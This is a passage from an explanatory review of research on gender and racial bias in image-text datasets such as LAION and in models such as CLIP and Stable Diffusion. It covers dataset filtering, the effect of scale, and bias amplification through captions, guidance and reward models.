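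The race labels could also inflate the result. If the classifier relies partly on setting, it may be more likely to label a man "Middle Eastern" when he is standing in a desert with a rifle than when he is sitting in an office. Crime and conflict would then affect both the caption and the label. The three models that supplied the training labels had to agree, but that doesn't prevent this error if they all make the same mistake. Still, label errors would have to be very large to produce a threefold increase by themselves, and the classifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

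Training treats the caption paired with an image as correct, whether it is a news report or an insult. Girrbach and colleagues also tested how far gender patterns in the data predict the behaviour of trained models. They could not reach a conclusion on race because too few of the relevant captions accompanied images of people who were not white.

### Positive and negative captions

Girrbach and colleagues also scored the tone of the captions with VADER, a program that scores text from −1 to 1 using a list of positive and negative words. They ignored captions that scored 0. Among the rest, 33% of captions for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The Middle Eastern group had the highest negative share, at 40%, and the lowest average score, at 0.03. The White and Southeast Asian groups had the highest averages, at about 0.11. Classifiers that learn tone from examples rather than a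 word list gave similar results.

VADER will probably score a caption as positive if it advertises a woman's body with words like "beautiful" and "perfect", so women's higher scores are compatible with the sexual captions that Birhane and colleagues found.

The scores also combine any difference in the kinds of pictures each group appears in with any difference in the words writers use for similar pictures. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* comes closer to separating the two. The researchers covered up the people in COCO photographs, matched scenes with darker-skinned people to similar scenes with lighter-skinned people, and kept the closest matches, 876 photographs in all. Captions for the lighter-skinned group had an average VADER score of 0.073, compared with 0.059 for the darker-skinned group, a statistically significant but very small difference. So crowd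 workers chose slightly more positive words for lighter-skinned people in similar scenes, but the larger gaps in LAION-400M could come mostly from the pictures themselves.

### Topics linked to each group

For their last analysis of the dataset, Girrbach and colleagues had a model write a new description of each person, since alt text often says little about the people in a picture. They trained networks called sparse autoencoders to find recurring themes in these descriptions and matched the themes to a list of 2,392 topics. They then measured how strongly each topic was linked to each combination of race and gender:

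link = log [P(group and topic) / (P(group) × P(topic))]

If a group appears in 10% of descriptions and a topic in 5%, they would appear together in 0.5% of descriptions by chance. If they actually appear together in 1%, the ratio of the actual rate to the chance rate is 2, and the link is positive.

The strongest links for Middle Eastern men included Islam, firearms and the military. For Black men they included basketball, American football and assault, and for Black women they included poverty and hunger. Southeast Asian people were linked to markets, food and natural medicine. Several topics linked to white people could apply to anyone, such as ageing and men's health for men, and flowers and pregnancy for women. Girrbach and colleagues take this as evidence that white people are the default in the dataset. This resembles COCO's workers leaving out the word "white", but here the pattern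 comes from what the pictures show and how a model describes them.

Some of these links follow from how Girrbach and colleagues built the race labels. They trained the classifier on pictures whose captions named a country or an ethnic group, so South Asian men are unsurprisingly linked to cricket and kabaddi, a contact sport popular in India. Other links are probably errors. The sport of curling ranks second for Black women, perhaps because the descriptions often mention curly hair. Southeast Asian people were linked to the programming language Java, but Girrbach and colleagues left that topic out of their summary after noticing that the descriptions referred to the island.

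## What filtering removes, and whether more data helps

LAION's makers discarded most of the image-text pairs they had collected because CLIP gave them low scores. Such a filter can change how often each group appears in the dataset, even though it has no rules about gender, race or religion.

### One cut-off, unequal losses

For LAION-400M, the cut-off was a cosine similarity of 0.3. DataComp, a benchmark for comparing filtering methods, instead keeps the highest-scoring 30% of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs. With a larger version of CLIP, that puts the cut-off at 0.243.

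Both rules treat a CLIP score as a measure of quality. But as Birhane and colleagues pointed out in their 2021 audit, CLIP's makers had found that it gave about 14% of Black people's faces labels such as "animal" and "gorilla". Much smaller errors can skew a dataset. Suppose a crawl finds 800 photographs of church weddings and 200 of Hindu weddings, all with accurate captions. CLIP learned from fewer photographs of Hindu weddings, so it scores each one 0.03 lower than a comparable photograph of a church wedding. The photographs in each group are spread evenly over five scores.

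| | Scores | Kept at 0.30 | Kept at 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 church weddings | 0.34, 0.32, 0.31, 0.29, 0.27 | 480 | 640 |
| 200 Hindu weddings | 0.31, 0.29, 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 | 40 | 120 |
| Hindu share (20% at first) | | 7.7% | 15.8% |

The filter applies the same cut-off of 0.30 to every pair, but it discards 40% of the church weddings and 80% of the Hindu ones. A score gap of 0.03 has such a large effect because many pairs score close to the cut-off. The same can happen within a group. If CLIP gives higher scores to photographs of female nurses than to those of male nurses, the filter will discard a larger share of the photographs of men.

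### Who the DataComp filter dropped

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (*Who's in and who's out?*, 2024) ran DataComp's filter on a sample of 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, which left 3.84 million. They then compared pass rates, meaning the percentage of each group's pairs that the filter kept. CommonPool doesn't record who is in the pictures, so they inferred this from captions, faces and websites.

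The researchers first searched the captions for identity words, ignoring "white" and "black", which mostly described clothes. Captions with "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. Some of this may be the filter working as intended. Pornographic sites often fill captions with keywords, and a string of keywords describes its picture poorly, so part of what the filter removed under "lesbian" could be spam.

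Some combinations of words also suggested stereotyping. Captions with Asian or Latin American identity words passed more often if they also mentioned women than if they mentioned men, and the reverse was true of "European". Captions with "queen" or "girl" also passed more often if they mentioned women, while those with "technology", "career" or "person" passed more often if they mentioned men. But Hong and colleagues chose the 20 widest gaps in each direction from words that could appear in as few as 100 captions, so some of the gaps, such as those for "Texas" and "comfortable", are probably due to chance.

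To study faces, the researchers ran Amazon's Rekognition software on 100,000 pictures and analysed the 11,000 or so with exactly one face. There were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. Girls and teenage women outnumbered boys and young men, and their pictures passed the filter more often. Above the age of 20, men outnumbered women and their pictures passed more often, with pictures of older women especially likely to be removed.

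Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification," meaning that the groups that were already scarce lost the largest proportion of their pictures. This holds for gender and roughly for age, but their figures for race don't fit it. They grouped faces by race by using CLIP to match them to the most similar faces in the Chicago Face Database, a set of studio portraits of people who had stated their race and gender. This method classified about 67% of the faces as white. Asian faces had the lowest pass rate, which fits exclusion amplification, but white faces had the second lowest, below Latino and Black faces. The filter kept 35% of the pictures of Black men and 29% of those of Black women. So it raised the Black share of the faces, at least as CLIP classifies race. However, pass rates don't show which pictures of Black men got through, and a filter that kept stereotyped pictures more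 often than others could raise a group's share and still make its portrayal worse.

Losses differed most clearly by language. English made up 35.5% of the captions and 48% of those passed, which implies a pass rate of only about 20% for all other languages together. Filtering therefore raised the English share to roughly 57%. Spanish, Dutch and French came next, and less common languages tended to lose more. Websites with non-Western country domains also had lower pass rates, and American and British news sites had higher pass rates than news sites from elsewhere. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the gap between Western and non-Western countries shrank and sometimes disappeared. Much of the regional loss therefore probably comes from filtering out languages that CLIP hardly learned.

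None of this proves that CLIP rejected a picture because of the person in it. One group's pictures may come from websites with better alt text, and a fair filter would then keep more of them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the causal question open. The cause doesn't change each group's share of the filtered data used to train a model.

### Filters for explicit pictures

Dataset makers usually add a second filter for sexual or violent content. LAION-400M came with only a flag, which its makers attached to fewer than 1% of the images, according to *LAION-400M* (2021). Users had to remove the flagged images themselves, and the flag had missed most of the pairs with sexual terms. DataComp removed explicit pairs before it applied the CLIP cut-off, but Hong and colleagues still found 211 sexually explicit captions among about 400,000 pairs. The CLIP filter then removed all but 11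 of these captions. It removed 95% of them, compared with 70% of pairs in general, so it helped here, though nobody designed it for this purpose. Hong and colleagues estimate that 250,000 to 450,000 explicit captions would remain if all of CommonPool were filtered this way, but an estimate based on 11 captions is very rough.

A stricter filter can also remove many acceptable images, as OpenAI found in 2022 while preparing the data for its text-to-image model DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company trained classifiers to detect sexual and violent images and set them to miss very few, accepting many false alarms. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break any of OpenAI's rules.

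To see the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers may have been more likely to label a picture of a woman as sexual.

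If there had been 100 captions for each word, 86 for women and 94 for men would remain, so women's share would fall from 50% to 48%. A change that small could hardly turn a mixed set of chief executives into a nearly all-male one by itself. The filter may have removed a much larger share of women from pictures of chief executives, or the few samples OpenAI looked at may have exaggerated the effect. OpenAI published no count of the pictures.

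OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the pictures left after filtering more weight in training. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. That leaves twice as many cats as dogs, so counting each dog picture twice restores the balance.

With real data nobody knows in advance which kinds of picture the filter has thinned out, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. The weight is

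weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the picture's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. For the cats and dogs, the formula gives 0.75 and 1.5, so each dog again counts twice as much as each cat. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple, because a more powerful one might have learned to recognise exactly what the filters remove instead of detecting broad categories that had become rarer.

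After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. When OpenAI retrained the filtered model with the weights, its images for the examples that had gone wrong came much closer to the unfiltered model's. The weights were meant only to restore the unfiltered model's behaviour, so they don't correct its existing bias toward men for "a ceo".

For its next model, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for content such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave it more training data and, the company reports, reduced the model's bias against generating images of women.

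### Whether scale drowns out noise

Some developers argue that careful cleaning matters less as datasets grow. *Into the LAION's Den*, a 2023 audit by Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, calls this the "scale beats noise" narrative. One of its examples is Google's ALIGN paper, which presents a larger dataset as a way to avoid heavy curation.

More data does help with random errors. If one in ten captions containing "lorry" belongs to an unrelated picture, the wrong pictures have nothing in common, so a model trained on a million examples can still learn to link the word with lorries. Stereotypes, however, follow a consistent pattern. Five times as much data from the same sources as LAION-400M would contain five times as many pairs that link "Latina" with sexual terms. Their proportion would stay the same, and the model would have more examples from which to learn the link.

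To find out what happened in practice, Birhane and colleagues compared captions from LAION-400M with captions from LAION-2B. They took 100,000 from each of the files that make up the two datasets, or 3.2 million and 12.8 million in total. A language program called pysentimiento estimated the probability that each caption was hateful, aggressive or targeted at a particular group. The Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions above a chosen probability:

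Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions above the threshold / captions checked)

With a threshold of 0.5, the rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B, a difference of about five captions in every 10,000. The abstract reports a relative increase of "nearly 12%", which is cautious because it compares the highest plausible rate for the smaller dataset with the lowest plausible rate for the larger one. The central estimates differ by 15%. The number of such captions rises from about 1.2 million to about 8 million, mostly because the dataset is larger.

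So growth did not dilute the hateful text, but the comparison can't show that growth made it worse, because LAION's makers also lowered the CLIP cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. When they released LAION-400M, they wrote that 0.28 "also seemed okay in many cases" but that they preferred the more conservative 0.3. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) suspect in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* that LAION's makers relaxed the cut-off to reach 5 billion pairs. The 2023 audit mentions another possible reason for the difference, which is that the larger crawl may have drawn on worse parts of the web.

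Pysentimiento is also imprecise on alt text. It gave a probability of 0.902 to a political headline about spending on illegal immigrants and 0.967 to what looks like the title of a sadomasochistic picture. The rate therefore includes partisan news and pornography as well as hate speech.

An NSFW filter would not have removed most of these captions. LAION-2B's NSFW classifier, which is newer than LAION-400M's, rates each picture from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe) without using the caption. Among pictures above the recommended limit of 0.5, about 6% had captions that pysentimiento rated as probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the rest. But the classifier flags so few pictures that deleting them all would leave roughly two-thirds of the hateful captions. Some of the worst, including threats of sexual violence against women, accompanied inoffensive pictures.

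### Labelling faces as criminal

In their 2024 study, Birhane and colleagues examined 14 versions of CLIP from OpenCLIP, a public collection. Some were trained on LAION-400M and others on LAION-2B. Three designs were available with both datasets. ViT-B-16 and ViT-B-32 each have about 150 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and ViT-L-14 has 428 million.

The test pictures were 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone has a neutral expression and wears the same grey T-shirt. For each portrait, the models had to choose among eight descriptions, such as "a photo of a criminal". The other seven labels were "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief" and "suspicious person". This table gives the percentage of each group that the models labelled "criminal", first for LAION-400M and then for LAION-2B.

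| | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89 → 49 | 99 → 80 | 12 → 77 |
| Latino men | 84 → 38 | 98 → 51 | 2 → 71 |
| White men | 63 → 27 | 89 → 33 | 8 → 61 |
| Asian men | 42 → 10 | 89 → 10 | 0 → 29 |
| Black women | 44 → 33 | 81 → 8 | 21 → 41 |
| Latina women | 21 → 14 | 16 → 1 | 4 → 39 |
| White women | 13 → 21 | 9 → 1 | 2 → 23 |
| Asian women | 7 → 2 | 11 → 0 | 0 → 7 |

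With more data, the two smaller models used "criminal" less for almost every group, while the large one used it more for every group. The abstract reports increases of 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in the large model, but these are percentage points. The rate for Black men rose more than sixfold. Black men had the highest rate in five of the six columns, and Black women had the highest in the other.

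The large model trained on more data labelled Black and Latino men more harshly, but it did not give many more of them an accusatory label. The share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose by about 65 points, while the share labelled "suspicious person" fell by about the same amount. Latino and white men showed the same shift. The share of Asian men labelled "human being" rose by 50 points. White women had the largest fall in "human being", at 56 points, and increases in both "criminal" and "suspicious person".

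Only one of the eight labels, "human being", is neutral, and it is an odd caption for a portrait. Few people on the web would write it, so CLIP may match it badly with any face. Birhane and colleagues admit that a synonym for "human being", another sentence template or another model could reverse the findings. The training runs also differed in length and in the number of pairs per batch. Only one model of the large design was trained on LAION-2B, so it is unknown how much the result would vary with retraining. Still, the ranking was consistent across all these models, with Black and Latino men nearly always above white and Asian men.

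### Size or source

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tried to separate the effect of a dataset's size from the effect of its origin. They compared OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million private image-text pairs, with OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B, each in a small version (ViT-B-32) and a large one (ViT-L-14). They tested the models on about 11,000 portraits from FairFace, a set balanced by race and gender, and 4,934 photographs from PATA, which shows people in settings such as offices.

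Their main measure, Max Skew, is the relative gap between two groups. If a model labels 12% of one group as criminals and 8% of another, the skew is (12 − 8)/8 = 0.5. For race, they average it over all pairs of groups. These are the results for crime labels:

| Pictures and model | Gender: OpenAI | Gender: LAION-400M | Gender: LAION-2B | Race: OpenAI | Race: LAION-400M | Race: LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
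| FairFace, small | 1.19 | 0.45 | 1.07 | 1.81 | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| FairFace, large | 0.23 | 2.18 | 2.65 | 5.28 | 2.76 | 4.02 |
| PATA, small | 1.09 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 3.59 | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| PATA, large | 0.20 | 3.10 | 1.24 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 4.64 |

Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the source of the data matters more than its size. The table gives this some support. Replacing OpenAI's data with the same amount of LAION's changes the skew by 1.6 on average, in one direction or the other, and moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B changes it by 1.0.

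Their more specific conclusions are less reliable. In the abstract, they write that LAION's data improves gender fairness and worsens racial skew, but for crime labels, three of the four rows show the opposite of each claim. They also write that every measure got worse with the larger LAION dataset, but in their full results, which include labels for warmth and assertiveness, skew rose in 14 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 10. OpenAI has never released its data, so an effect attributed to "source" could come from any difference between the two collections, such as their mix of languages or choice of websites.

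A ratio like Max Skew is also unstable when a label is rare. The large LAION-2B model gave a crime label to only 3% of the FairFace portraits. In the 2024 study, a model of the same design trained on the same dataset labeled 77% of Black men as criminals. The portraits were different, but the wording and choice of labels probably account for most of that gap. Neither figure measures how often CLIP would label someone a criminal in ordinary use.

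Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues studied 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets and found that the choice of training data predicts a model's bias (*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*).

The best test of size alone comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image-text pairs and drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion from them. The three datasets therefore have the same composition, unlike LAION-400M and LAION-2B. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so models with less data trained on each pair more times.

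The extra data helped with things that are rare on the web. When models had to identify where a photograph of a household object was taken, their accuracy rose from 35.9% with 10 billion pairs to 41.7% with 100 billion. Scores on standard tests built on mostly Western pictures hardly improved. Differences in accuracy between regions and income groups shrank. But the larger dataset had no effect on how often the models favoured one gender overall, or on how strongly they linked gender to occupations. This would be expected if more data averages out random errors but not stereotypes.

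Wang and colleagues also filtered their data with CLIP, which left 5 billion pairs. Models trained on these pairs did worse on tests of cultural diversity. The filtered set contained only English alt text, so the loss of other languages may explain part of the worse results.

Their bias tests cover gender and jobs, and more data may affect other stereotypes differently. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* examines 43 CLIP models for the snap judgments people make about faces. Judgments about qualities a photograph can't show, such as trustworthiness and sexuality, appeared only in the models trained on the largest dataset.

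## How patterns in the data become stereotypes in the model

A model learns a stereotype when a consistent pattern in the data helps with its training task, so a larger dataset does not dilute the stereotype. CLIP's task is to find the picture that belongs to a caption. Suppose a batch has 1,000 pictures of people, and 10 of them have "nurse" in the caption. Nine of the 10 nurses are women, and so are 445 of the other 990 people. Judged by gender alone, a woman in the batch has a 2% chance (9 in 454) of being one of the nurses and a man has a 0.2% chance (1 in 546), which makes the woman about eleven times as likely to be a match. Gender is weaker evidence than a uniform or a hospital bed, but it still helps CLIP find the right picture. Using it lowers the training penalty, so training moves the list of numbers that represents "nurse" towards the lists that represent pictures of women.

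If most of the nurses pictured in a dataset are women, a model learns to associate nurses with women even if no caption mentions gender, because the pictures show it. Leaving gender out of the captions may even strengthen the link. If a picture of a female nurse is captioned "a nurse on the night shift", the model can connect her appearance as a woman only to the word "nurse", whereas the caption "a woman working as a nurse" also includes the word "woman".

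A diffusion model learns the same link in another way. When noise hides almost all of a training picture, the caption is the best clue to what the picture shows. If nine in ten pictures captioned "nurse" show women, the estimate with the smallest average error is closer to a picture of a woman. A model that reproduced its data exactly would show women in nine out of ten pictures of nurses, even if every caption was polite and accurate.

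### Scoring an association

To measure how far a word leans towards one gender in CLIP, Girrbach and colleagues use this score:

score = (mean similarity to women's pictures − mean similarity to men's pictures) / standard deviation of all the similarities

Suppose the text "nurse" has cosine similarities of 0.32 and 0.26 with two pictures of women, and 0.24 and 0.18 with two pictures of men. The means are 0.29 and 0.21, which differ by 0.08. The standard deviation measures how widely the four numbers spread around their overall mean of 0.25. They differ from it by 0.07, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.07. The average of the squares of these differences is 0.0025, and the square root of that is 0.05. The score is

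0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6

A positive score means the word is closer to pictures of women, and a negative score means it is closer to pictures of men. The division puts different words on the same scale, since a gap of 0.08 is large if a word's similarities hardly change from picture to picture and small if they vary a lot.

The score also depends on the test pictures. If they show women indoors more often than men, a word like "receptionist" could score as female partly because of the indoor setting. Girrbach and colleagues therefore repeated their test with three sets of pictures, one of which contains only faces.

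### Comparing the data with the models

Researchers tested whether the gender balance of the images matching a word in the training data predicts the model's bias for that word. They used 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", that each appear in at least 100 LAION-400M captions. For each category, they took the matching images that showed only women or only men and calculated the share with women. They then compared these shares with the association scores of CLIP models trained on LAION-400M.

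They also had two versions of Stable Diffusion produce pictures for prompts like "A picture of a sailor". For each category, they aimed for 100 pictures with exactly one person of clear gender and calculated the share of women.

R² measures how well a straight line predicts the model's bias from the data shares, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction). For CLIP, it was 0.71 with test pictures from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with the other two sets. For Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 in version 1.1 and 0.63 in version 1.4.

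Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that the data explain 60–70% of gender bias. That percentage is the reduction in squared error, which is larger than the reduction in the typical error. Suppose the share of women in a model's pictures of a category typically differs from the average across categories by 20 percentage points. Guessing the average every time then gives a mean squared error of 20², or 400. With an R² of 0.64, the best straight-line prediction from the data removes 64% of that and leaves 144, which corresponds to a typical error of 12 points instead of 20.

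The figure doesn't mean that 60–70% of stereotyped pictures come from the data, or that balancing the data would remove that much bias. It also doesn't show whether a model exaggerates the imbalances in the data. Suppose the share of women ranged from 30% to 70% across categories in the data, and a model doubled each category's distance from 50%, so that the range in its pictures was 10% to 90%. The points would still lie on a straight line, and R² would be 1.

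The result is a correlation, but for CLIP it is fairly persuasive. These CLIP models learned to match words and pictures from LAION-400M alone, so their bias can hardly come from another dataset. It is still unclear which features of the data matter. Captions for a mostly female job may also mention dresses or children, and those words could explain part of the correlation. Girrbach and colleagues leave such indirect links to later work. The evidence for Stable Diffusion is weaker, because it was trained on parts of LAION-5B, which is related to LAION-400M but is not the dataset Girrbach and colleagues counted. Its text encoder also comes from OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on private data.

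Some of the unexplained 30–40% must be measurement error, since a share based on 100 pictures can easily be 5 points off by chance. The rest could come from indirect links, a nonlinear relationship, or amplification by the model. All of these figures are for gender. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the category words appeared with people who were not white.

Ghate and colleagues found that the choice of training data predicts a CLIP model's bias, while the model's architecture makes little difference. They used a score much like the one above to measure how closely a model associates groups of people with pleasant and unpleasant words or pictures. Models trained on data that had gone through sophisticated quality filters tended to score higher, by about 0.6 when the filters were themselves neural networks. But the 26 tests also include harmless associations, such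 as flowers being more pleasant than insects, so a higher score can partly mean that a model has learned common associations better. Other differences between the datasets could also contribute, because they did not retrain one model on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data.

### White people as the unmarked default

Linguists call "lion" unmarked because it is the default word, used for a male or for the species, and "lioness" marked because it names only the female. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested whether CLIP has a similar default for people. They compared each of 86,744 face photographs from FairFace with "a photo of a person" and with seven labels that named a race or ethnicity. The "person" label was the closest match for 47.9% of white faces, fewer than 17% of Middle Eastern faces, and at most 5% of faces in each of the other five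 groups.

There were similar gaps by gender and age. When the alternatives specified a gender, the plain label came first for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. When they specified an age range, it came first for more than half of people in their thirties and forties, but only 6.7% of those over 70.

The likely cause is a habit seen in COCO, whose caption writers rarely called a white person white. If web authors do the same, CLIP's training data will pair many pictures of white people with words like "person" and few with "white person". Nobody outside OpenAI can check this in the data. Alternatively, "white" may be a poor label for people because captions often use it for clothes and walls. But "black" has the same problem, and CLIP still chose a racial label for almost all Black faces.

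*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeated the test on three sets of faces with a simpler choice between the plain label and the one that names the person's race. The model chose the plain label for white faces 51%, 54% and 33% of the time. In two sets, it chose the plain label much less often for the other groups. The differences between sets suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the photographs.

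A model that treats white people as the default can lighten the skin of people in a picture, as Wolfe and Caliskan showed in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (2022). They used an older kind of generator that adjusts a picture repeatedly until CLIP scores it as a closer match to the prompt. They gave it studio portraits and the prompt "an American person". The skin became lighter for people of every race, and a patch on the forehead became 35% brighter in the portraits of Black people. The prompt did not mention skin, so the change came from what CLIP associates with the word "American". Modern generators don't work this way, but Balestri describes a similar default in Stable Diffusion, whose pictures for "a person" most resemble light-skinned Western men.

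### Why some models amplify

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, gave bias amplification its standard definition. They studied models that label photographs with an activity and the people taking part in it. For each activity they calculated

bias towards women = pictures with women / (pictures with women + pictures with men)

Amplification compares a gender's share of the people doing an activity in the training pictures with that gender's share in the labels the model gives to new pictures from the same source. It is the second share minus the first. Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84% in the model's labels, an amplification of 18 points.

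Cooking was an extreme case. Zhao and colleagues measured amplification for the majority gender in each activity, and it averaged 5.0 points. It averaged 7.2 points for activities in which one gender already had more than a 70% share. Fewer than half the activities showed any amplification, but some increases were large. Women's share of people "serving" rose from 60% to 88%, and men's share of people "tuning" something rose from 88% to 100%. For a second model, which labelled objects in COCO, amplification averaged 3.6 points.

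A labelling model can become more accurate by exaggerating a pattern in its data. Suppose 100 photographs of people cooking are too dark to show gender, and 66 of the cooks are women. A model that labels every cook a woman is right 66 times. A model that labels a random 66% of the cooks as women is right only about 55 times, because 0.66 × 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 0.55.

Training a generator does not favor exaggeration in the same way. If its pictures matched the distribution in the data, 66% of the cooks in them would be women. Seshadri and colleagues therefore call amplification in text-to-image models a paradox, and they investigated whether it was real.

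### When captions and prompts differ

"The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation" compared the gender balance of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures with that of its training data for 62 occupations. For each occupation, the researchers generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of a/an engineer at work", and selected 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation. On average, the generated pictures were 12.57 percentage points further from an equal split between women and men than the training pictures.

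But the captions differed considerably from the prompts. On average, 59.5% of them stated the person's gender, and they did so more often when that gender was unusual for the job. For example, captions mentioned gender for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones.

As in the invented chef example, excluding pictures whose captions state gender can remove much of the apparent amplification. For engineers, it removed all of it. Women made up 25% of all the training pictures and only 10% of the generated ones, but they also made up 10% of the training pictures whose captions did not state gender. They made up 40% of those whose captions did.

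Captions and prompts differ in other ways too. Many captions with the word "president" are about company presidents or the heads of associations, while Stable Diffusion generates images of national leaders when a prompt includes "president" without further detail. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the 500 captions most similar to each prompt, and finally used the captions themselves as prompts.

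| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions that don't state gender | 4.35 |
| Captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Captions used as prompts, only those that don't state gender | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure includes captions that state gender, which makes the model look better than it is. The model only has to follow those captions, and it did so 98% of the time. The 2.05 points for captions without gender words are a better measure.

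The remaining amplification also depends on the wording of the prompt. In the comparison that averaged 4.35 points, amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of a/an [occupation]". Attorneys were mostly male in a "portrait photo" and mostly female "at work". Seshadri and colleagues explain about two-thirds of the original gap, but some prompts still produce results more skewed than the comparable captions.

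Seshadri and colleagues' result suggests a different cause for the bias, but people who type "engineer" still get very few women. If the cause is a mismatch between captions and prompts, developers could reduce that mismatch by rewriting captions to resemble what people type, one of the remedies the paper proposes.

### The text encoder

Seshadri and colleagues could not measure how much of the skew comes from CLIP's text encoder. More recent studies have looked at the encoder directly.

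*FAIRT2V* (2026) examined text-to-video models, which use prompts much as image generators do. It encoded neutral prompts for 16 occupations with CLIP and found that the encodings formed gender-related clusters. The direction and strength of each occupation's gender lean correlated with the gender shift in the videos. The paper concludes that the text encoder is the main source of the bias. The correlation doesn't establish that, because the encoder and the video network could each have learned the same stereotypes from similar data.

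*LightFair* (2025) comes closer to a controlled test for Stable Diffusion. It reduced bias in the text encoder, which made the pictures less biased too. It also measured bias before and after the denoising network and found that this network amplified the bias the encoder introduced. The experiment doesn't show that the encoder caused all the bias that altering it can correct, just as adding "female" to a prompt can change the picture without revealing why the model produced a man before.

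### Guidance strength

Guidance exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes, so in principle it should also exaggerate any association between the prompt and gender. Take a dataset in which men are 60% of all people and 70% of chefs. The odds of a man are 60/40 = 1.5 overall and 70/30 = 2.33 among chefs, so the word "chef" multiplies the odds by 2.33/1.5 = 1.56. In an idealised model, guidance of strength w applies that factor w times:

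odds of a man = 1.5 × 1.56^w

At w = 1, the model produces 70% men, as in the data. At w = 4, the odds are about 8.8, which is a share of 90%, and at w = 7 the share is 97%. If "chef" had no association with gender, the factor would be 1 and guidance would leave the share at 60%. Real generators follow this formula only loosely, because they apply guidance step by step to noisy pictures, but it shows how a modest association can turn into a nearly uniform result without any change to the trained model.

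A small controlled study supports this. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on datasets with a known bias, then varied only the settings used to generate pictures. In one dataset, each handwritten digit usually appeared on a particular background colour. In another, most young faces were female and most old faces male. The models' pictures were less biased than the data when the guidance setting was low and more biased when it was high.

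These models were tiny, with pictures at most 64 pixels wide. Roos and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, but varied the number of denoising steps instead of guidance. For the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", between 94.9% and 98.7% of pictures matched the male stereotype, and the share tended to rise with the number of steps. Picture quality soon levelled off while the bias kept growing. Roos and colleagues did not estimate the share of men among lawyers in the training data, so the result shows that a setting can change the skew, but not that it amplifies a skew in the data.

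### Tuning to preferred pictures

After the main training, many developers tune a generator towards pictures that people like. They show people several pictures for the same prompt, ask which is best, and train a second model to predict the answers. This reward model then scores the generator's pictures, and further training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Any preference for certain kinds of people can pass into the generator through these scores.

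Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, isolated the effect of the scores that reward models give to pictures. They started with pictures of people from particular groups and used prompts that did not mention race or gender. They kept the generator and the prompt fixed and adjusted only the starting noise to raise each picture's score. When they did this with ImageReward or HPS, two widely used reward models, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures of Black people as white. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the pictures of women became pictures of men.

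A separate test used prompts that named a group, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". When each picture was adjusted to score higher on a third reward model, PickScore, the share that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Because the prompt and generator stayed the same, the scores must have caused these changes. The size of the effect may be different in ordinary tuning, which changes the generator for all prompts instead of adjusting one picture at a time.

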